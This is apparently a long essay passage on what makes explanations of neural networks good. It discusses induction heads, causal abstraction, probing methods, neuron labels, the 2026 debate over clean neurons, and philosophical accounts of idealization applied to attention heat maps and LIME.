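Attention weights are much more informative as parts of a circuit that researchers have described. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a pattern of the form "A B ... A" with B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) identified induction heads in small transformers. Suppose a model reads "Captain Ruiz met Doctor Chen. Then Captain" and has to predict the next word, where each word is one token for simplicity.

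1. In an early layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies information about the word there. The vector at "Ruiz" now records that "Captain" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Captain". The key at "Ruiz" comes partly from the information that the first head copied, so it matches the query. "Ruiz" gets a high similarity score, and the softmax gives it most of the weight.
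3. The induction head multiplies the value vector at "Ruiz" by this weight. Its output matrix turns the result into a higher score for "Ruiz" as the next word.

The query and key matrices determine where the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it does with the content. In *Making sense of transformer success*, Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2025) apply Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism to the induction head and conclude that it is one. Its entities include layers, vectors and matrices, and its activities are the operations the matrices perform on the vectors. They add that the induction head contains lower-level mechanisms, since it combines finding a match with copying a word.

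A heat map of the later head would shade "Ruiz" strongly when the model reads the second "Captain". The shading represents the same number as in step 2, but it doesn't show why that number is high or what it leads to. The circuit description implies that the head would do the same for any repeated token, while someone who saw only the map might guess that the head responds to names. Researchers do find induction heads by giving models repeated sequences of random tokens. Earlier mixing between positions, which is step 1 of the circuit, also makes a heat map hard to interpret, because the vector at "Ruiz" contains information about "Captain".

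Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. One of their two main arguments, as Angius and colleagues describe them, is that models suddenly improve at in-context learning during training, at the same time as induction heads form. This alone is weak evidence, since something else could form at the same time and cause the improvement.

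The other argument comes from an intervention in which Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key included some information from the previous token, which performs step 1. Models with a single attention layer normally cannot form induction heads, because they have no earlier layer to perform that step. With the change, one-layer models also showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier in training. Disabling induction heads in small models also harmed in-context learning. For large models, the researchers described their evidence as correlational.

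The account of how a head completes "A B ... A" is therefore better supported than the claim that such heads explain in-context learning in general. Angius and colleagues say that "in-context learning" refers partly to a capacity whose parts nobody has fully specified, so an account at that level is closer to a mechanism sketch.

Step 2 explains a high weight by a match between a query and a key, but in a large model the two vectors may contain many kinds of information. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to find out which kinds produced the match. They first approximate each position's vector as a sum of features, which are directions that often have a recognizable meaning. If the vector at the reading position is Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ and the vector at the other position is Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ, the similarity score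 is

s = (1 / √dₖ) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (W_Q uᵢ) · (W_K vⱼ)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so a researcher can look for the pairs that raised or lowered the score. This kind of analysis makes a weight something to be explained as well as something that explains. In the Anthropic experiment on harmful questions, for example, features related to harm and refusal lowered the scores on the correct option. The breakdown leaves out whatever the features fail to capture. It also explains a score and not yet a weight, because the softmax compares each score with those at all the other positions.

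### Mapping an explanation onto the network

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a mathematical model of the brain explains a phenomenon only if the model's elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Otherwise the model only redescribes the phenomenon. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) quotes their two conditions. The model's variables must correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organizational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables to causal relations in it.

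In explanations of neural networks, a heat map or circuit diagram replaces the neuroscientist's model. A heat map meets the first condition because every shade corresponds to a real weight. It fails the second if the reader takes darker shading to mean a larger push toward the verdict, because that relation does not hold in "plot was dreadful". The description of the induction head meets both conditions, at least in the small models where researchers have checked each step.

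Some philosophers think the demand is too strict. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that a model neuroscientists use to explain neural behavior doesn't fit the mechanist framework. She regards it as a minimal model, like physicists' account of fluids near their critical points. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) raises a similar problem with examples from computational neuroscience. These cases count against the claim that *all* explanations are mechanistic.

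Causal abstraction formalizes the mapping demand. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied it to language models in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and tests the match with interchange interventions, which copy values from one run into another. Méloux and colleagues used such interventions on their XOR networks.

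For the induction head, the algorithm has two steps: find the position after the earlier occurrence of the current word, then copy the word at that position. The attention weights should correspond to the first step and the value vectors to what the second step copies. Let the first input be "Captain Ruiz met Doctor Chen. Then Captain" and the second "Captain Okafor met Doctor Lind. Then Doctor". The algorithm then makes these predictions:

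| Copied from the second run | Position the head reads from | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After "Captain" | Ruiz |
| Attention weights | After "Doctor" | Chen |
| Value vectors | After "Captain" | Okafor |
| Both | After "Doctor" | Lind |

The second row is the strongest evidence because neither run produces "Chen" without the intervention. In a real model, other heads might also help predict the name, so changing one head could have only a partial effect. Researchers usually repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the share of correct predictions, called interchange intervention accuracy.

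The columns of this table correspond to parts that the architecture already separates. In most studies, researchers have to find where the network encodes a variable, often as a direction spread over many neurons, and they use a computer to search for the mapping between the variable and the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

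A network's internal vectors usually retain enough information to tell its inputs apart. A sufficiently flexible mapping can therefore recover the input from the vector and calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs, even if the network never calculates it. For an interchange, the mapping can also find a vector that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. Sutter and colleagues showed this with language models that had random parameters, using the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The models could not do the task, yet the mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

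Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about physical objects in 1988. He claimed that any ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton if one is free to choose what its states stand for. Interpretability researchers usually guard against this by allowing only linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues argue that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't justify this restriction, so researchers need a separate reason to think that networks encode information linearly.

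Attention weights have an advantage here because we can locate them without training a mapping. If the predictions in the table pass a test, a trained mapping could not have produced that result. This advantage holds only where the steps of the algorithm line up with the parts of the architecture. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), attention heads and neurons often have no clear functional role of their own.

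### What researchers should look for

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain networks by their internal mechanisms, and philosophers disagree about what the field should aim for. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, want an account of how a trained system works as a whole. They criticize what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy of developing separate explanation methods for separate situations. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image would be accurate, but it wouldn't explain why the model classified the image by the label rather than the fruit. Researchers could explain this once they found neurons in CLIP that respond to both an object and its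 written name.

The example shows that knowing the mechanism can answer a question that a heat map can't. A few neurons were enough, so it doesn't show that anyone needs an account of the whole system. Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires more, since nobody can test a system on every input it might receive. That is a good reason to want a complete account, but researchers may not be able to get one, and Google DeepMind's team has stopped trying.

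Rabiza sees more use for heat maps. He describes the search for a mechanism as breaking a system into parts and operations, finding which parts perform which operations, then putting the results together in a model. Heat maps can help with the first stage, though he accepts that they may not be complete explanations by themselves. His main example is the work of Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI on neurons that detect curves in images. They traced how simple filters combine into lines and then curves, and built the algorithm they had inferred into a new network from scratch. Rebuilding a part is a demanding test of how well it is understood, because a part built from a mistaken or incomplete description is unlikely to work.

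Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to be about the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace a continuous causal chain and be falsifiable. An attention heat map can meet all of these requirements except the third, because it shows only one link of the causal chain. The first requirement limits what any mechanistic explanation can cover, because a language model only produces probabilities for the next token, while the product people use may also search the web, run programs or call other models. Even a perfect account of an induction head would not explain a failure caused by interactions between these parts.

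Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network contains a single ideal explanation. Williams and colleagues reject a similar assumption, that a network has "One True Decomposition". They point out that biologists can describe a neuron's firing as a simple step in one mechanism or as a whole mechanism of ion channels, and that neither description is the real one. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

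The two positions are closer than they sound, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation for a person depends on the precision she needs. But the two sides would respond differently when two methods divide the same network into different features. Someone who expects a single right answer would conclude that at least one method is wrong, while Williams and colleagues would first ask whether the methods serve different purposes. Their approach fits the induction head well, since it can be described as a two-step algorithm or as a series of matrix multiplications. The approach becomes too permissive if it allows descriptions that make conflicting predictions about the same intervention, because at most one of those can be right.

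Hu and colleagues focus more on the inferences that lead to an explanation than on the explanation itself. They propose treating the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a head or a circuit, as a hypothesis, and they separate several claims that researchers tend to conflate. A network may contain information without using it. A component may affect the output without doing the job researchers attribute to it. Even if researchers know what each component does, they may not know how the components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues add that all these inferences depend on how the researchers took their measurements.

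Zebra finches illustrate the difference between affecting a behavior and having a particular role in it. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing properly, but permanently destroying the same region causes only a temporary problem. The sudden change disrupted circuits downstream, so its effect exaggerated the region's own contribution. Similarly, a large effect from disabling an attention head is not enough to show that the head has a particular role. Researchers should say what operation they think the head performs and predict which later quantities will change and which won't.

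An experiment on mice shows a way to find out how parts depend on one another. During the delay before a planned movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area become active. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to the planned pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each half could evidently keep the plan going and restore the other, which silencing one half alone would not have revealed.

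Hu and colleagues also recommend checking which parts of an explanation stay the same across conditions, and reconsidering what to study if the answer is surprising. They cite findings that a circuit's algorithm can remain much the same during training and across model sizes even as the components that carry it out change. Someone who wants to know why language models in general repeat "Ruiz" after "Captain" should therefore study the algorithm, but explaining why one model did so on one occasion still requires finding the heads that produced the repetition.

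## Whether the label on a signal is right

The account of how a model comes to write "Ruiz" after "Captain" cites a head and describes its job, which is to find where the current word appeared before. Most explanations that cite an internal signal include such a description. For example, a researcher may report that a head "tracks the subject", or that a direction among the model's vectors "stands for gender". If the description is wrong, the explanation is wrong too, even if the signal did cause the output.

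Suppose that one number in the film-review classifier's vectors is high at "dreadful", "tedious" and "waste", and that a researcher labels this signal "criticism of the film". In "plot was dreadful", the signal accounts for all of the −2.0 word score. Setting it to zero, with the attention weights held fixed, raises the total from −0.54 to 0.06 and makes the verdict positive, so the signal caused the negative verdict. But suppose it responds to words for unpleasant experiences, and is just as high at "terrifying" in a rave review of a horror film. The intervention would have given the same result under either label. To find out which label is right, the researcher needs reviews for which the two labels imply different values of the signal.

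Williams and colleagues trace some of the confusion to the word "feature", which researchers use both for a signal inside the model and for the property of the input it supposedly stands for. Philosophers call the signal the vehicle and what it stands for the content. A label is a claim about content, so zeroing the signal, which tests a claim about the vehicle, does not by itself show that the label is right.

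### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns them into tests for language models. A pattern of internal activity represents a property, such as a word's part of speech, if:

- the pattern carries information about the property;
- the system uses that information to perform its task;
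- the pattern can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on a particular input.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

The third condition exists because people often want to explain a model's mistakes. In Harding's example, BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the internal vector to indicate a noun, without altering its other information, and check whether BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence.

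*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the conditions to a network that takes two pairs of items and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. Part of the network normally tracks whether the items in one pair match, and later parts use this to produce the answer. When that part treats two different items as the same and the final answer is wrong, it seems natural to call this a misrepresentation that helps explain the error.

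*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to the first two but drops the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Another reason for caution is that a researcher who likes the label "criticism of the film" can protect it from any counterexample by saying, for instance, that the signal misrepresents "terrifying" as criticism. This defense is reasonable if such cases are rare, but a label that often needs it is a poor guide to what the signal will do. Harding accepts that when two properties nearly always occur together, there may be no fact about which of them a pattern represents.

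### Attention heads with grammatical labels

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, gave some of BERT's 144 attention heads grammatical labels. For each word in a set of newspaper sentences, they found the other word to which a head gave the most attention and checked it against the grammatical link that human annotators had marked. One head picked out the verb for 86.8% of direct objects, and another picked out the noun for 94.3% of determiners, such as "the". A rule that always chose the word at the best fixed distance scored 40.0% and 51.7% on these two tasks. No head did well on grammar as a whole, and the best scored 34.5%.

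These results satisfy the information condition, since the weights carry information about which verb a direct object belongs to. The label "direct object" is less certain, because the 86.8% was measured only on words that *are* direct objects. A head that linked every noun to the nearest verb might also score well. Clark and colleagues observed that words other than nouns mostly attended to a special separator token in this head. That narrows the possibilities, but the head could still be linking every noun to the nearest verb.

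The scores do not test the other two conditions. For example, BERT might be asked to fill in the blank in "The chef who burned the soup baked the ___". If the head links the blank to "baked", and BERT uses that link as the label implies, moving the attention elsewhere should make "bread" less likely. If the head wrongly links the blank to "burned", moving the attention to "baked" should make "bread" more likely. Without results like these, the label "this head finds the verb" describes where the head attends but does not yet explain any of BERT's answers.

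### What a successful probe shows

Most internal vectors cannot be checked against a grammar as directly as attention weights can, so researchers train probes to read properties from them. Harding explains why a successful probe is evidence of information. If Z is the property and h the vector, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone sees the vector and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss, the usual measure of its error, can never be lower than the remaining uncertainty. A low loss therefore guarantees that the vector carries information.

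A probe's success at reading a property from a model's activations does not guarantee that the model uses that property. For example, a film-review classifier's vector at "dreadful" identifies the word, so a probe could learn to output that the word has eight letters, though the classifier may never use the number of letters. A powerful probe can also compute a property that the network never computed, just as an overly flexible mapping can in causal abstraction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found that probes for sentiment can succeed even on untrained networks.

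Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. They gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might always have tag 17. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing each word's tag. They subtracted the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on real parts of speech, and called the difference selectivity. The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks.

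| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the small network could have got most of its score by memorizing words. The choice of layer also depends on the measure. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate, at 96.6%, but had a higher selectivity, at 31.4.

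Harding interprets a control task as a way to help decide which probes are plausible stand-ins for how the rest of the model reads the vector, assuming the model does not work by memorizing tags. Probes can also be used, more modestly, to locate layers that deserve a closer look. Neither use shows that the later layers read the property at all.

### Removing the information

Harding would test whether the model uses the information by intervening on the vector. The change must make every plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural changed these to about 50% each, that would support the hypothesis.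 A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not, since the singular verb would still be far more likely.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) carried out an approximate version of this test on BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to read a property, then removed from each vector everything that the probe could read. If W is the probe's matrix and W⁺ its pseudoinverse, the new vector is

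h′ = h − W⁺Wh

Since Wh′ = 0, the probe now gives the same output for every word. The researchers trained another probe on the new vectors, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until linear probes did no better than guessing the most common class. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

They then measured how often BERT still predicted the word at each position, with the word itself visible in the input. Before any removal, it was right 94.1% of the time.

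| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the commonest class | BERT after removing the property | BERT after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect quite accurately where phrases started, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information hurt them far more than removing random directions did. An explanation based on phrase boundaries would have cited information that was in BERT's vectors but made no difference to this task.

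Harding points out that the method removes only what linear probes can read, so a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property, and that the removal can also damage information about other properties stored along the same directions. This damage is a serious concern for parts of speech, because Elazar and colleagues removed 264 of the vector's 768 dimensions. Removing random directions controls for the number of dimensions but not for what else those particular dimensions contained. The phrase result is more secure, because they needed to remove only 36 dimensions and nothing got worse.

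Copying in a vector from another sentence is less disruptive, but Harding notes that it assumes the other vector represents the property correctly, which may be what is in doubt. She suggests instead adjusting the vector step by step to change one probe's prediction, while penalizing any change in other probes' predictions.

### Labels drawn from the strongest examples

Researchers often label a neuron without a probe, by searching a collection of text for the sentences that activate it most and looking for what those sentences have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this method can mislead. They repeated the search on several collections, including Wikipedia and books, and found that the top sentences for one neuron could suggest a clear concept in one collection and a different, equally clear concept in another. A researcher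 who had used only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the label.

They attributed the illusion partly to each collection containing only a small slice of possible English sentences. The top ten sentences show what the neuron responds to most within that slice, but not how it responds to other text or what its moderate activations mean. A label based on those sentences is a hypothesis that needs testing on text from other collections.

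In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect that matched their labels. By then many researchers had stopped trying to interpret single neurons. They believed that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, an idea known as superposition. They instead trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks meant to disentangle the concepts.

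### How researchers test labels now

Researchers have since returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the units of sparse autoencoders do. Labeling methods have also improved. *NeuronScope* (2026) repeatedly compares its labels with the neuron's real activations and revises them, and the resulting labels match those activations better than labels written in one pass.

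The most thorough recent tests come from the AI company Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and describe each one, then tested the descriptions in several ways.

In the detection test, a second model read the description and judged whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Labels that are too broad can still score well in that comparison. If a neuron fires only for Colorado, the label "American states" would do well, because random text seldom mentions a state. Passages about Utah would be a harder test, because they fit the label but don't make the neuron fire.

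In the simulation test, the model predicted the neuron's activation word by word from the description, and the researchers replaced the real values with the predicted ones. Where the neuron fired strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. The test is evidence about both content and use, since later layers could not use values from a wrong description in the same way. The researchers also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely to work if the labels only summarized the top sentences in one collection.

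All of these tests start from what makes a neuron fire, but explaining an output also requires knowing what the neuron contributes to it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when it fires does not mention John. The neuron's triggers make it seem to have two unrelated jobs, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

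### The dispute over legible neurons

The Goodfire tests followed Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which drew wide attention in October 2026. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition.

He had helped find that evidence, including a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape found in both.

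Each neuron can push in two directions, positive and negative, which Cammarata calls its poles. From a preliminary audit of another Qwen model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023 the OpenAI labeling project, which he started, had rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. He attributes much of the apparent disorder to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

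Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These responses could count as one job or several, and the share of "clean" neurons changes with that choice. Tigges and colleagues leave less room for such choices by grouping a neuron's activations according to which other neurons drive it and which use its output. They find that most neurons have a single such group, or one that matters far more than the rest.

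*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, an older image model, in which combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations matter is an open question.

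In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but notes that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations. The BERT illusion makes this concern pressing, because a label that holds on ordinary text could fail on the inputs that lead to such behavior.

In another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons an explanation might have to cover. Tigges and colleagues had found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they studied, at each step, raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about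 286,000. The study did not test any labels, though its author promises a test of the 90% figure. If that figure held for the largest Gemma model, roughly 29,000 of the neurons behind each token would still lack one clear function, and someone explaining a single token would have to decide which of the other 257,000 to mention.

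## Idealization and misleading simplification

Nobody could follow an explanation that mentioned all 286,000 neurons behind one token, so any usable explanation of a large network leaves most of it out. Many explanations also make false simplifications. Scientists do this too, and their simplified accounts often explain very well, so falsehood alone can't disqualify an explanation of a neural network. But some false simplifications are misleading, and researchers need a way to tell them from the ones that explain.

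### Omission, approximation and idealization

An idealization is a falsehood deliberately included in a scientific account to serve one of the account's purposes. Physicists imagine planes without friction, and economists imagine buyers who are perfectly rational. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the map of the London Underground as an everyday example. The map omits a lot of detail, which is not itself idealization, but it idealizes the winding tunnels by drawing them as straight lines.

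Elgin (2022) points out in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that every representation omits something, so an omission doesn't make an account false. An approximation is false but close to the truth. She notes that it may be slightly wrong in every case, right in nearly every case with a few large errors, or right about a total but not about any individual. An idealization doesn't have to be close to the truth. For example, biologists often assume that a population is infinite, though no real population is anywhere near that.

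The numbers in the heat map for "plot was dreadful" are correct, including the weight of 0.6 on "plot", but the map omits the word scores. It is a mistake to read the shading as the importance of each word. That reading would be right for an imaginary classifier in which every word's vector had an equally large effect, no word influenced another word's vector, the words' effects added up, and no later layer changed the result. Defending the heat map as an idealization means treating the real classifier as if it were this imaginary one, much as physicists treat a real gas as an ideal gas.

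Not every such simplification works. Sullivan describes a 2021 model of nitrogen pollution by the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. The assumption did not last, because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. A heat map can mislead in the same way by attributing one word's influence to another.

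### Three accounts of the ideal gas

The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T:

PV = nRT

Here n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. The usual derivation assumes that the molecules take up no space and exert no forces on one another. Both assumptions are false, yet the law explains why the pressure in a sealed can rises when the can gets hot.

Michael Strevens holds that an explanation should contain only the factors that make a difference to the outcome. He finds them by starting with a full causal story and removing whatever he can while the rest still entails the outcome. An idealization may distort only the factors removed this way. In *Depth*, Strevens applies this to Boyle's law, according to which the pressure and volume of a gas are inversely proportional. The standard explanation leaves out long-range forces and treats molecules as infinitely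 small, so that they never collide. On his view, a knowledgeable reader can learn from this obvious falsehood that collisions make no difference to the law.

Physicists can check this with a more accurate equation, the virial expansion:

PV / NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

N is the number of molecules and k is Boltzmann's constant. The term with B corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with C for interactions among three, and so on. When the gas is thin, V is large, so the corrections nearly vanish and the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. At room temperature and normal atmospheric pressure, carbon dioxide takes up about 0.5% less space than the law predicts. At 50 times that pressure it takes up about 30% less, so ignoring the interactions causes a significant error.

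Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, allows more falsehood than Strevens does. She thinks scientists understand a phenomenon by grasping a causal pattern in it, a regularity, perhaps with exceptions, in how changing one thing changes another. Most phenomena contain many such patterns. If a can of hairspray heats up in a parked car, the ideal gas law describes one pattern and the greenhouse effect of the car's windows is another. The pattern a person needs depends on what they want to understand.

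For Potochnik, whether a falsehood is acceptable depends on the researcher's purpose. For example, assuming an infinite population removes genetic drift, the effect of chance on which genes spread. This helps a biologist who wants to isolate the role of natural selection, but is useless to one who is studying drift. If a biologist wants to describe all the important influences on a trait, the assumption is acceptable only if drift was not one of them. Unlike Strevens, Potochnik thinks the first biologist may ignore drift even if it made some difference to the outcome, as long as it did not swamp selection.

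Elgin calls a useful falsehood of this kind felicitous, and thinks it works by exemplifying a real feature, as a paint sample exemplifies a color. Her examples include diagrams of the earth's orbit, which usually show a long, thin ellipse, although the real orbit is almost a circle. Such a diagram is correct if the reader concludes only that the orbit is an ellipse. The ideal gas law similarly exemplifies how pressure, volume and temperature are related, and a competent user doesn't conclude from it that molecules have no size.

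These accounts would judge a heat map differently. Suppose a user wants to know which word made "plot was dreadful" negative. Strevens would reject the map as an answer because it ignores the word scores, which make a difference to the verdict. Potochnik would also reject it for this user but could accept it for a researcher who wants to know which positions the layer tends to read from. Elgin's account puts more weight on how people read the map. Like the diagram of the orbit, the map is unlikely to mislead someone who knows what to take from it, but most people who see a shaded word have no such guidance.

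Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, doubt that the falsehoods in idealizations themselves contribute to understanding. Anyone who works through the virial expansion can learn that interactions between particles hardly matter in a thin gas, without assuming that they don't exist. The false assumption only makes the calculation easier and the point more noticeable. They also reject the idea that a falsehood is valuable whenever it leads people to a truth. In their example, people grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by imagining that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. Elgin would reply that the more accurate equation can hide the pattern, because a reader who sees the extra terms will assume that they matter.

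This dispute makes little difference to someone judging a heat map, because both sides need the same facts. Sullivan and Khalifa note that if the interactions between gas molecules had not dropped out of the accurate calculation, the idealization would have wrongly marked them as irrelevant. An idealization can therefore be checked by putting back what it left out and seeing whether the answer changes. Physicists had to work out the virial expansion before they could do this for gases. For a neural network, the accurate version already exists, because the network itself can be run in full.

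### Rudin's objection and Fleisher's reply

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". She was criticizing methods such as LIME, which explain a trained model by fitting a second, simpler model to its behavior. She reasoned that if the simpler model agreed with the original on every input, nobody would need the original, so when developers keep the original, the explanation must disagree with it somewhere. Rudin concluded that developers should use models simple enough to understand directly for high-stakes decisions.

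The first part of Rudin's argument is sound, but a simple model that is wrong about some inputs can still be right about the one being explained. LIME fits its simple model to small variations on a single input, so someone asking about one film review needn't care that the simple model would misjudge a very different one. The argument also applies only indirectly to attention weights. The original model computed the weights themselves, but the usual reading of a heat map replaces that model with an imaginary classifier, and the argument applies to that classifier.

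The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in 2022 that scientific models have the same two faults. They work differently from the things they represent and make some wrong predictions, yet people gain real understanding from them. He argued that LIME resembles an idealized scientific model in three ways: it is simple enough for people to follow, it flags some features as unimportant by setting their influence to zero, and it picks out one causal pattern from the enormous number in a large network. For example, LIME showed that one image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The network did not compute the simple sum that LIME fitted to it, but the sum revealed an important fact about the network.

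Fleisher's reply refutes the claim that such explanations can never give understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation does. A bad model can also be simple, set factors to zero and direct people's attention to one pattern. Fleisher accepts this, and says that the explanatory model must also earn support from its predictions, as a scientific model does. He also concedes that existing methods often disagree about which features mattered.

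### Sullivan's framework

Sullivan objects that Fleisher's defense shows what these methods aim for but not whether they succeed. Her framework, whose name stands for "separating idealizations from deceptive explanations", is meant to determine whether they do. An idealization can fail at any of the framework's four stages, or because two stages don't fit together. The ideal gas law, for example, passes all four.

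| Stage | What researchers must settle | The ideal gas law |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the explanation is for, and what people need to know for that | Understanding how pressure, volume and temperature are related |
| Idealization practice | Which way of simplifying suits that purpose, and why it is justified | Distort only what makes no difference |
| Ideals and rules | Which values guide the practice, and which test shows that they are met | The law must still follow from what is left |
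| Explanation for users | Whether its readers know that it is an idealization, and where it stops working | Physicists know that it fails at high pressure |

The first stage matters because explanations of AI systems serve more purposes than explanations in physics do. A bank's customer may want to know why a model refused her a loan, or what she could do to get one. Telling her to pay down her debt can be good advice even if the main reason for the refusal was something she can't change, such as her race. Sullivan accepts leaving out the main reason when the purpose is advice, as long as nobody presents the advice as the explanation of the decision.

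She adopts Strevens's view as a working hypothesis for the second and third stages and turns it into three possible rules. Let b be the original model and e the explanatory one.

- **Map:** e(x) = b(x) for every input x. The two models always give the same output.
- **Elimination:** b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, where X is the full set of features. Removing any of them leaves the original model's decision unchanged.
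- **Prob:** P(rule holds for x) > t. One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

The first rule is too weak by itself, because two models can agree on every output for different reasons. Elimination tests the explanation's content, but somebody has to repeat the test for each decision. The third rule may suit a developer looking for bugs, but a person affected by a decision wants the actual reason for it, not the most probable one.

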